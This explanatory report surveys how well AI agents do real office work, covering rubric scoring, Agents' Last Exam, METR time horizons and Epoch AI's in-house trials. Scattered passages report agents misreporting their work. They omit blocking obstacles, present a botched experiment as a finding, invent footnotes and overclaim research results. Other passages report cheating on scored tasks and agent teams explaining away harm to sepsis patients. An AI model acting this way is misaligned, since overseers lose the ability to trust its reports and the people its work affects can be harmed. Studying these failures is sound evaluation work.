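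Artificial Analysis worked out the smallest set of files an agent would have to read to pass each check. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Weaker models' pass rates fell more as the number of files grew. Scattered information explains only some of the failures, because even the strongest models failed almost half the checks that required no searching.

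Less obvious errors also take longer to check for. A manager won't notice that a forecast ignores a price change agreed in a meeting unless they know about the meeting or read the transcript. A better model may therefore save less staff time than expected from its score.

Agents can catch some faults by looking at the finished product. Fable 5 inspected images of its work about 21 times per task and Claude Opus 4.8 about 12 times, and these two scored highest for presentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked about once every ten tasks. But looking at a slide won't reveal a fact that the agent never found.

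### Ninety per cent of a rubric

Suppose a finance manager asks an AI to prepare the month's supplier payments. The AI has to produce a payment file for the bank and a one-page summary. The work is graded on a rubric of ten equally weighted checks. The file must include every approved invoice, contain no duplicates and use the right currencies, for example. Another check is that every payment goes to a verified bank account, and another is that the summary fits on one page.

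An email, apparently from the company's haulier, gives new bank details. The company's payment policy, in another folder, requires someone to phone a supplier before changing its account. In the team chat, a warehouse worker mentions that somebody has broken into the haulier's mailbox. The first AI reads only the email, so it changes the account. It does everything else correctly and scores 90%, but if the manager sends the file to the bank, the haulier's money will go to a criminal.

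A second AI connects the three sources, puts the haulier's payment on hold and explains why, but its summary is a page and a half long. It also scores 90%, and the manager can shorten the summary in five minutes.

| Scoring method | First AI: forged account | Second AI: long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks passed | 90% | 90% |
| Full completion | Fail | Fail |
| Verified accounts required, then share of the other nine checks | 0% | 89% |

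The first method can rate disastrous work as nearly finished, and the second fails a whole task over a small blemish. Real rubrics include layout checks. In the public example project, Artificial Analysis' *AA Briefcase Lite*, a market overview fails one check if it is longer than a page, or if it fits on one page only because the agent made the paper larger than A3. Some of the 97% of tasks that Fable 5 didn't fully complete may therefore have needed only light editing.

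The third method, called a gate, separates the two cases, but it works only if the designer knows beforehand which mistakes are fatal. An agent can also make a mistake that no check covers, such as inventing a fact. Artificial Analysis addresses this in its version of a legal test from Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. Judges compare each deliverable with the source documents, and one that contains a serious invention gets no credit, even if it passes every item in the rubric.

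### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is much broader than AA-Briefcase. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from finance and law to brain imaging and game design. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Yiyou Sun said the team wanted to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027.

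Professionals submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. They had to supply each project's input files, software and expected deliverable, along with a way to check it. Reviewers rejected projects that nobody could check objectively. "Design a role-playing game with monsters" would fail this requirement, but rebuilding an existing game would pass, because a program can compare the rebuilt game with the original. Programs do most of the grading, and most tasks have a condition the agent must meet to score any points. In a machining task, for instance, the agent scores zero if the cutting tool would collide with something, however accurate the rest of the work is.

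These rules suit routine work, but an expert supplies the input files and so has already done much of the searching. The test therefore measures professional skill better than it measures the ability to find scattered information. The researchers classified Claude Opus 4.7's failures and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute mainly to a lack of knowledge of the field.

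The public tasks fall into three tiers. Near-Term has tasks that agents could partly do at launch, Full-Spectrum has at least one task from every field, and Last-Exam has the hardest tasks. A few tasks belong to more than one tier. The best system at launch, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, passed 24.0% of all public tasks. No system passed more than one of the 38 hardest.

Later reports of scores near 59% refer to a different measure, a mean score that includes partial credit. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reports a mean score of 59.3% and a pass rate of 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the same table.

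| Tier | Public tasks | GPT-5.5: pass rate | GPT-5.5: mean score | Opus 5.5: pass rate | Opus 5.5: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% | 53.7% | 83.9% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% | 15.8% | 33.9% |

Opus 5.5 passed six of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier, which was previously out of reach. Costs have fallen even faster. GPT-6 Luna passes 25.0% of all tasks, about as many as the best system did when the benchmark launched. A full run costs $21, compared with about $600 for GPT-5.5.

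The newest results come from a revised set of 122 tasks, on which GPT-6.2 Astra has the best pass rate, 47.5%. Part of the rise comes from the new task set. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6% of the revised tasks, 8.4 points more than on the original ones, and Opus 5.5 gains about five points. Only 19 of the 122 tasks are in business and finance and two are in law, so an agent could raise its score by improving at engineering or biology without getting better at office work.

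### Other recent tests

Agents score lower on narrower tests of financial and tax work. In *DAYJOB* (2026), agents produce documents such as insurance appeal letters, credit memos and audit papers from mixed healthcare and finance records. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* results for tax work cover 50 assignments, with 1,789 files, that require agents to spot issues the client may have overlooked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is again the best model, passing 10.8% of attempts. An attempt passes if it earns at least 95% of the rubric, so a few trivial faults don't explain the low pass rate.

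Snorkel AI runs similar tests. The best models pass 30.5% of its insurance underwriting tasks, where the evidence is incomplete and spread over several places, and 25.1% of its finance tasks. On a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, the best agent passes 15.8%. The tasks and pass marks differ, so these numbers can't be compared with each other, but the best agent fails most of the time on all three tests. The work they cover is more like an accountant's or an underwriter's than a clerk's.

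Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to tests that choose tasks to match the whole economy, as *GDPval* and *Agents' Last Exam* do. They argue that many ordinary tasks don't justify paying for the best models, so a test of those models should concentrate on fields where they will matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on their own test with 19.3%. Their approach is sensible for tracking the most capable models, but it is a poor way to measure progress toward a drop-in knowledge worker, because it deliberately leaves out fields such as government and real estate, which employ a lot of clerks.

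### Obstacles that agents don't report

A manager can work with an unfinished job if the agent says what is missing. In the payment example, an agent that couldn't open one supplier's statement could say so, and somebody would find the file. If it instead leaves the supplier out and reports that the payments are ready, the company learns about the problem when the supplier complains.

OpenAI found this behaviour in its own models when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. They took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, so an employer who runs the same model in other software may need to add similar instructions.

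### Teams of agents

A company that replaced a department with AI would probably use many agents at once, each doing part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as responsibly as a single agent using the same model.

In one experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a patient with untreated sepsis dies. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving patients and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average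 cost to at least $1,445.

In one version, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a project manager agent divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, though, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so better models don't always have larger gaps.

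The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that somebody else will deal with a problem. Agents in a team were less likely to run the complete program and check whether it missed patients. When they saw harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Employers often want an agent to keep to its assigned task, but here nobody was assigned to check the whole program.

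Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Each reviewer approved or rejected one part of a program, while the critic agent that helped on the Remote Labor Index examined a whole project.

The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any file. This brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. Requiring agents to report their concerns to the manager was not enough.

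The evidence is limited to Anthropic's models and to tasks designed to have conflicting goals, which most office work doesn't have. But agents in an accounts department could also do each part of the work correctly and miss a problem in the whole. One might record the invoices and another match the bank lines, while neither asks why freight costs have doubled. Giving an agent permission to change every file would also be an awkward remedy there, because that agent could both enter a payment and approve it.

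## How long a task AI can complete

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so 40% on one test can't be compared with 40% on another. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a person needs to do it. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their speed doesn't affect the horizon. An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI works for eight hours.

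### How METR measures the horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is a single piece of work that would be hard to split among several people. A thousand one-hour maths problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem.

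METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. About four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no reliable human times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

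An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time and p is the agent's chance of success, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α. The number β determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is the task length at which they are four to one.

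GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points give a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.57. GPT-5 would have about a 36% chance of completing a task of four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon.

Among tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the chance of success differs from task to task. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 completed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

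### From minutes to a working week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at about an hour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the trend continued and held for real software work, within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

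METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expands the test set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more. The estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% and 57% for two GPT-4 versions. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and less to new testing software. The new estimates imply that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, rather than every 165. Some of the apparent speed of recent progress therefore depends on which tasks METR included.

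| Model | 50% horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), newer tasks | About a working week | Not given |

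The range for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR can locate the 50% point only if the agent fails enough of the long tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) also notes that METR had to guess the human times more often for long tasks than for short ones, and had measured them for only five of the 31 long tasks. Cotra's colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted by Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

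With so few informative tasks, small decisions in the analysis affect the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake in March 2026 lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cheating is another problem. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate.

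METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Longer tasks are hard to make, even with enough money. METR and Epoch AI built a task set called MirrorCode, but AI had already solved part of it before they finished, according to a reply from METR's staff in *You're gonna need a bigger boat*. The new tasks were also less representative than the old ones.

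Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November 2026, covers much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR also tried some tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

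### The arithmetic of reliability

An AI that gets payments right only half the time is too unreliable to pay suppliers. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons. Measuring those would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate them in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

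2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, with h as the half-life. An agent with an 8-hour horizon has a 92% chance of getting through any one hour, and eight such hours in a row bring it down to 50%.

The longest task an AI agent can do with a success rate of q is h × log₂(1/q), where h is the length of task it completes 50% of the time. If h is 8 hours, the agent has an 80% success rate on tasks of about 2.6 hours and a 99% success rate on tasks of about 7 minutes.

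In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per workflow. To have a 90% chance of completing 318 actions without an error, an agent has to get each one right 99.97% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per action, its chance drops to 73%, and at 99% it drops to 4%.

An agent that can correct its mistakes doesn't need to be nearly as accurate at each step. If it gets 1% of its steps wrong but finds and repairs 97% of those errors, it still has about a 90% chance of finishing 318 steps with no errors left. METR's horizons already reflect these repairs, because an agent that recovers during a run still passes. Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons horizons have grown.

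Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which models became less accurate after earlier errors when they answered without reasoning first. The model Qwen3, when allowed to reason, remained fairly stable after 100 turns. A model asked to check its work sometimes changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

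If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, because the agent would face the same risk twice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring this gives 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the agents completed 35% of them. In March, they completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with the 5% that squaring gives. The longer tasks may have been a different kind of work, but the half-life formula's estimates were too low both times.

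The formula also implies that the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The ratio was close to this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were about 55 and 20 minutes, but it was 5.5 for GPT-5. GPT-5's success rate therefore fell more gradually with task length than the formula predicts, so it was lower than predicted on short tasks and higher than predicted on long ones.

This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian looked at groups of repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task. If each attempt were an independent draw from a fitted curve like METR's, about 60% of the groups would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. An AI usually either can or can't do a given task, and chance matters less than the half-life formula implies. Some short tasks are beyond the AI, which lowers its success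 rate on short tasks overall, and some long tasks are easy for it.

The table shows the longest task that an agent with an 8-hour horizon could do at higher success rates. One column assumes a constant failure rate, and the other assumes that success declines with task length as gradually as it does for GPT-5.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Curve like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 1 hour 28 minutes |
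| 90% | 1 hour 13 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 95% | 36 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |

The figures for 95% and 99% are extrapolations well beyond the points METR reports. The predicted success rate on a 40-hour task is 21% with the gradual curve and 3% with the constant failure rate.

Consistent results let an employer find out which routine, recurring tasks an agent handles well and give it those. But they also mean that running a failed task again will often produce another failure.

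### Why real work is harder than METR's tasks

The people METR timed were new to each task, so METR treats a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project may be much faster. Comparing AI with a newcomer is reasonable for a drop-in worker's first week, but by the third month the employer will compare the AI with a clerk who already knows the job.

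METR's tasks also lack many of the difficulties of office work. A program can score all of them, and none involves dealing with other people or agents. Few require the agent to use a limited resource carefully, and a mistake has severe consequences in only a few. These differences undermine any claim that an AI with a one-week horizon can do a week of someone's job. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* takes its list of these differences from METR's paper and concludes that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because METR has found similar growth in horizons for other kinds of work.

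Software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Their reasons included poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. The tests check whether the code works, but maintainers also need to be able to change it later. Similarly, an AI could produce a spreadsheet with the right totals but type them in as numbers instead of writing formulas, so they wouldn't update when someone entered the next month's data.

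Dividing METR's horizon by a fixed number doesn't convert it into a horizon for acceptable work. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, they would accept only half of the agent's work even on tasks it always passed, so by their standard the agent would have no 50% horizon. In practice, the rejection rate probably varies with task length.

OpenAI's internal figures show 46% success on tasks of two to four hours, so the 50% horizon for this work is probably a little over two hours, far short of the working week on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes on real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than others had extrapolated from METR's data.

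Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Some of the remaining gap could come from how people estimate human time, since an expert who knows the company's code might finish a task several times faster than METR's contractors. The type of work mattered too, as OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

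### Other kinds of work

METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. In 2025 it found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. Epoch AI calculated that, with a 100-fold gap, a model with a five-hour horizon on software tasks might have a horizon of only three minutes on visual computer use. Computer-use horizons were doubling roughly twice a year, about as fast as the others, so they were about three years behind.

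The absolute figures are now out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark whose median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours. An agent with a horizon of a few minutes could not have done that. But agents can do much of the work in OSWorld 2.0 with code, so this result doesn't measure how far they have caught up at using the screen.

In some kinds of work, how long a task takes a person hardly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. METR found only a weak link for tasks that involve understanding video. Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of economically relevant tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian note. Without a reasonably strong link, a time horizon means little, because the AI will fail many tasks much shorter than the horizon and complete many longer ones.

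In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety looked for a time horizon in the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index and didn't find one. The success rates of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer. Models can't yet transcribe music well or test a real-time video game, although a skilled person can do either quickly. But they can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours.

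If the success rate barely changes with project length, β in METR's formula is close to zero. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects. If it completes about 16% at every length, it has no 50% horizon, because there is no length at which it completes half. The same would be true if it improved to 40% at every length.

This evidence is limited because Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 projects and GPT-5.5 on 15. Once the projects are divided by length, each group contains few successes, so a moderate link between length and success would be hard to see. The index also mixes different kinds of work. Suppose logos take a person five hours and AI usually fails at them, while data projects take 30 hours and AI often succeeds. The combined results would show no decline in the success rate as projects get longer, even if AI did worse on longer data projects than on shorter ones.

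Longer tasks were harder for AI on two tests closer to office work, *GDPval* and OSWorld 2.0, although many of the short OSWorld 2.0 tasks were also hard for agents.

### Dating the drop-in worker with a horizon

A forecaster who uses horizons to predict when the drop-in worker will arrive has to decide how long a horizon the job requires. The accounts clerk's month-end close takes a working week, and the best models have already reached a horizon of that length on METR's tasks. But the close isn't a week-long task in METR's sense, because much of it consists of short entries and checks that several people could share. The job mostly requires very high reliability on work that takes minutes, and the ability to keep track of unanswered questions for days.

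The two methods in the table above suggest that an agent with a 40-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 9 to 35 minutes. That might be long enough to handle one supplier's invoices, if accounts work were as easy for an AI as METR's software tasks. If horizons in accounts were one-fortieth as long, AI would need more than five further doublings to reach the same point. That would take about 19 months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or three years at the original rate of one every seven months.

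Such calculations also depend on the assumption that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for an AI, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why the relation between length and difficulty should stay steady for tasks longer than those METR had when they wrote. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis objects more broadly that benchmark scores can usually show which model is better but not by how much.

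The flat results for freelance work are a more serious problem for this method. If an AI fails at part of a job because the task is too long, the growth of time horizons gives some idea of when it will succeed. But if it fails because it misreads a badly scanned receipt, which a person might read in ten seconds, METR's trend can't be used to predict when it will succeed. A forecaster would have to track that kind of work separately.

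## Organisations that tried AI on their own work

Most tests leave out much of what a new employee must learn about how an organisation works and what its managers will accept. Some organisations have therefore tried AI on tasks from their own work and had the people who normally do that work judge the results. Epoch AI did this three times in 2026.

### Three of a researcher's own tasks

Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, made the first attempt in February. He chose three tasks that mattered in his job and that he expected to be hard for AI. He then spent between half an hour and an hour trying to get an AI to do each one.

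Ho first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild the interactive web page for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. Visitors to the page can change the model's more than forty parameters and see the effect on a set of graphs. Ho gave Claude Code the academic paper, the original page, descriptions of the graphs and the range of each parameter. He thought the job would take several days for someone who knew the paper. Claude Code soon produced a page that worked, but it lacked some features, such as a way to compare two sets of parameters, and many of its predictions were far from the real model's. In one scenario, economic growth started at 5% to 6% a year, fell to 3% as automation increased, and then rose again. An economist would probably find that odd, but an ordinary visitor might not.

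Ho then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already published, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He supplied the survey questions, the results and links to earlier articles. The first draft had no graphs or links to sources and left out some of the survey questions. It also suggested, without giving evidence, that forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity because the tests had received less public attention. Ho sent about forty comments in two rounds. Claude added the graphs and links but made new mistakes, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

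The remaining task, which was closer to clerical work, was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This takes a person about two hours of copying, formatting and attaching images. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy the whole text at once, so it read the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text into Substack but left out some footnotes and made up the rest. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

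Ho estimated when an AI would do each task well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Date by which he gave even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web page | Working page, wrong predictions, missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with too many errors to fix | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
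| Publish the article on two sites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho finds writing the article much easier than building the web page, but he expected AI to take longer to learn the writing. One reason is that it is harder to train a model to write well, because people disagree about what makes an article good, whereas developers can measure whether code works. Another is that there is more money in automating software engineering. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, compared with roughly 350,000 writing jobs that pay around $70,000.

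### Eleven tasks in October

In October, Epoch AI tried again with six models and 11 tasks, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new hire would. It had one attempt at each task, without help. A drop-in worker would start in much the same way, though a new employee could ask questions and would get comments on a draft.

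*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how well AI models did Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the items on Epoch AI's rubric on average. Epoch AI would judge an employee by the same items, so a task is ready to hand over only when the AI's work meets all of them.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model can produce) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Its report would have misled anyone who didn't check the experiment's setup.

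Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to learn from, but it crammed so much information into a chart that readers would have struggled to find the point. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. House style is a typical piece of unwritten knowledge. A designer can see from a few dozen published charts how much their colleagues leave out.

Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the clearly defined work.

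Epoch AI also dropped the task of making a basic chart because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. Leaving the task out made the results look somewhat worse. As a twelfth task with full marks and equal weight, it would have raised an average of 65% to about 68%. More importantly, a test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always consist of tasks that AI can't yet do, so its results don't measure the share of Epoch AI's work that is safe from automation.

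### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of the way

An AI could average 65% by doing two-thirds of the tasks perfectly or by doing two-thirds of every task, as with partial credit on OSWorld 2.0. Epoch AI's results were closer to the second, since Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised all the work if a person had submitted it.

The rubric items also differ in difficulty. When the models designed research projects, they could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. Researchers spend much less time on the suggestions than on the experiments, so the third of a rubric that a model misses can contain most of the work.

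An AI draft that scores 65% could save an employee time or waste it. Suppose a task takes the employee ten hours, and checking the AI's version takes one. If repair time matched the 35% of items that were missing, the employee would spend 3.5 hours on repairs, or 4.5 hours in all. If the missing items were the hard ones and accounted for 70% of the work, the total would be eight hours. If the employee threw the draft away, as Ho did with his article, and did the task from scratch, the total would be 11 hours, one more than without AI.

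The score is an equally unreliable guide to how many months of progress remain. Models might learn to do the last few items quickly if those depend on coding, or slowly if they depend on taste.

### The November results

Epoch AI published another round of tests, with newer models, on 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. People graded the work by hand, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

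Fable 5.1 had scored 65% a month earlier, so the newer version seems to miss about half as many items. It still didn't complete any task to the standard. Some of the rise may be due to chance, because an average over so few tasks can easily move by several points, or to differences in the tasks and grading.

Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than the other leading model on Epoch AI's own work. This is surprising because the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. An employer who chose a model by its index score would have had no reason to prefer Fable 5.2.

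Every, a 30-person business that publishes newsletters about AI and makes software, had a similar experience when it tried GPT-6.2 Astra on its own coding, writing, design and other office work. None of the team members who tried the model switched to it, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The team thought its writing was worse than before and that it stopped too soon when building complete programs. This is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's, because Every gave an overall impression and compared the model with other AI models, not with its staff. Some users quoted in the same post were delighted with the model, especially for difficult mathematics.

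Epoch AI also measured the models against the lower standard it expects of a contractor. Two Claude models met that standard when they analysed a data centre. This is skilled but routine work at Epoch AI, which maintains a public database of AI data centres. The result is more relevant to a drop-in knowledge worker than a failure to design a good research project. Companies usually have an employee check a contractor's work, so an AI at this level could be useful without being able to replace that employee.

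The models' weaknesses were clearest in the research tasks. They reused existing ideas, relied too much on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that does this can't be trusted to decide when its work is good enough to submit, and it may reject a correction from a colleague who knows better. In other tests, however, models have chosen experiments well, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads one of those tests.

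Epoch AI had already found similar problems in a separate research test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents' attempts to discover a new way of training AI models. The agents' best attempts, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, produced 15% of the improvement achieved by a technique from a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye add in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". The results are early and based on a single technique, and the work is much further from routine office work than a data-centre report is.

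### How Ho's forecasts have held up

Two areas of the October test, interactive data tools and short research reports, resemble the web page and article that Ho tried in February. The best models still fell short in both, as was likely given his odds of 10% and 5%.

The three failures don't show that Ho is an especially good forecaster. If success on each task was independent of the others, his odds implied a 77% chance that AI would fail all three by the end of the year. A complete sceptic who gave each task a 1% chance of success would have put it at 97%. The results do count against anyone who gave AI about an even chance at each task, because those odds imply only about a one-in-eight chance of three failures.

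Ho underestimated progress on METR's tasks, though. He estimated an AI's chances of rebuilding the web page by assuming that, by December, it would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about a day. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was already about a working week in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra still failed to make interactive data tools to Epoch AI's standard. Ho had suspected that the difficulty would be small errors that somebody has to find by trying out the page and looking at many graphs, and being able to do longer tasks doesn't necessarily help with those.

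His forecast about publishing an article is the most likely to have been too cautious. None of the five areas in October covered that kind of work, and agents have become much better at using software since February. But an agent still hasn't completed the task if it copies every footnote correctly and then attaches the wrong image.

### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* ran for about a month in 2025, much longer than Epoch AI's tasks, which each ended when the model submitted its work. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The AI shopkeeper, which they named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work.

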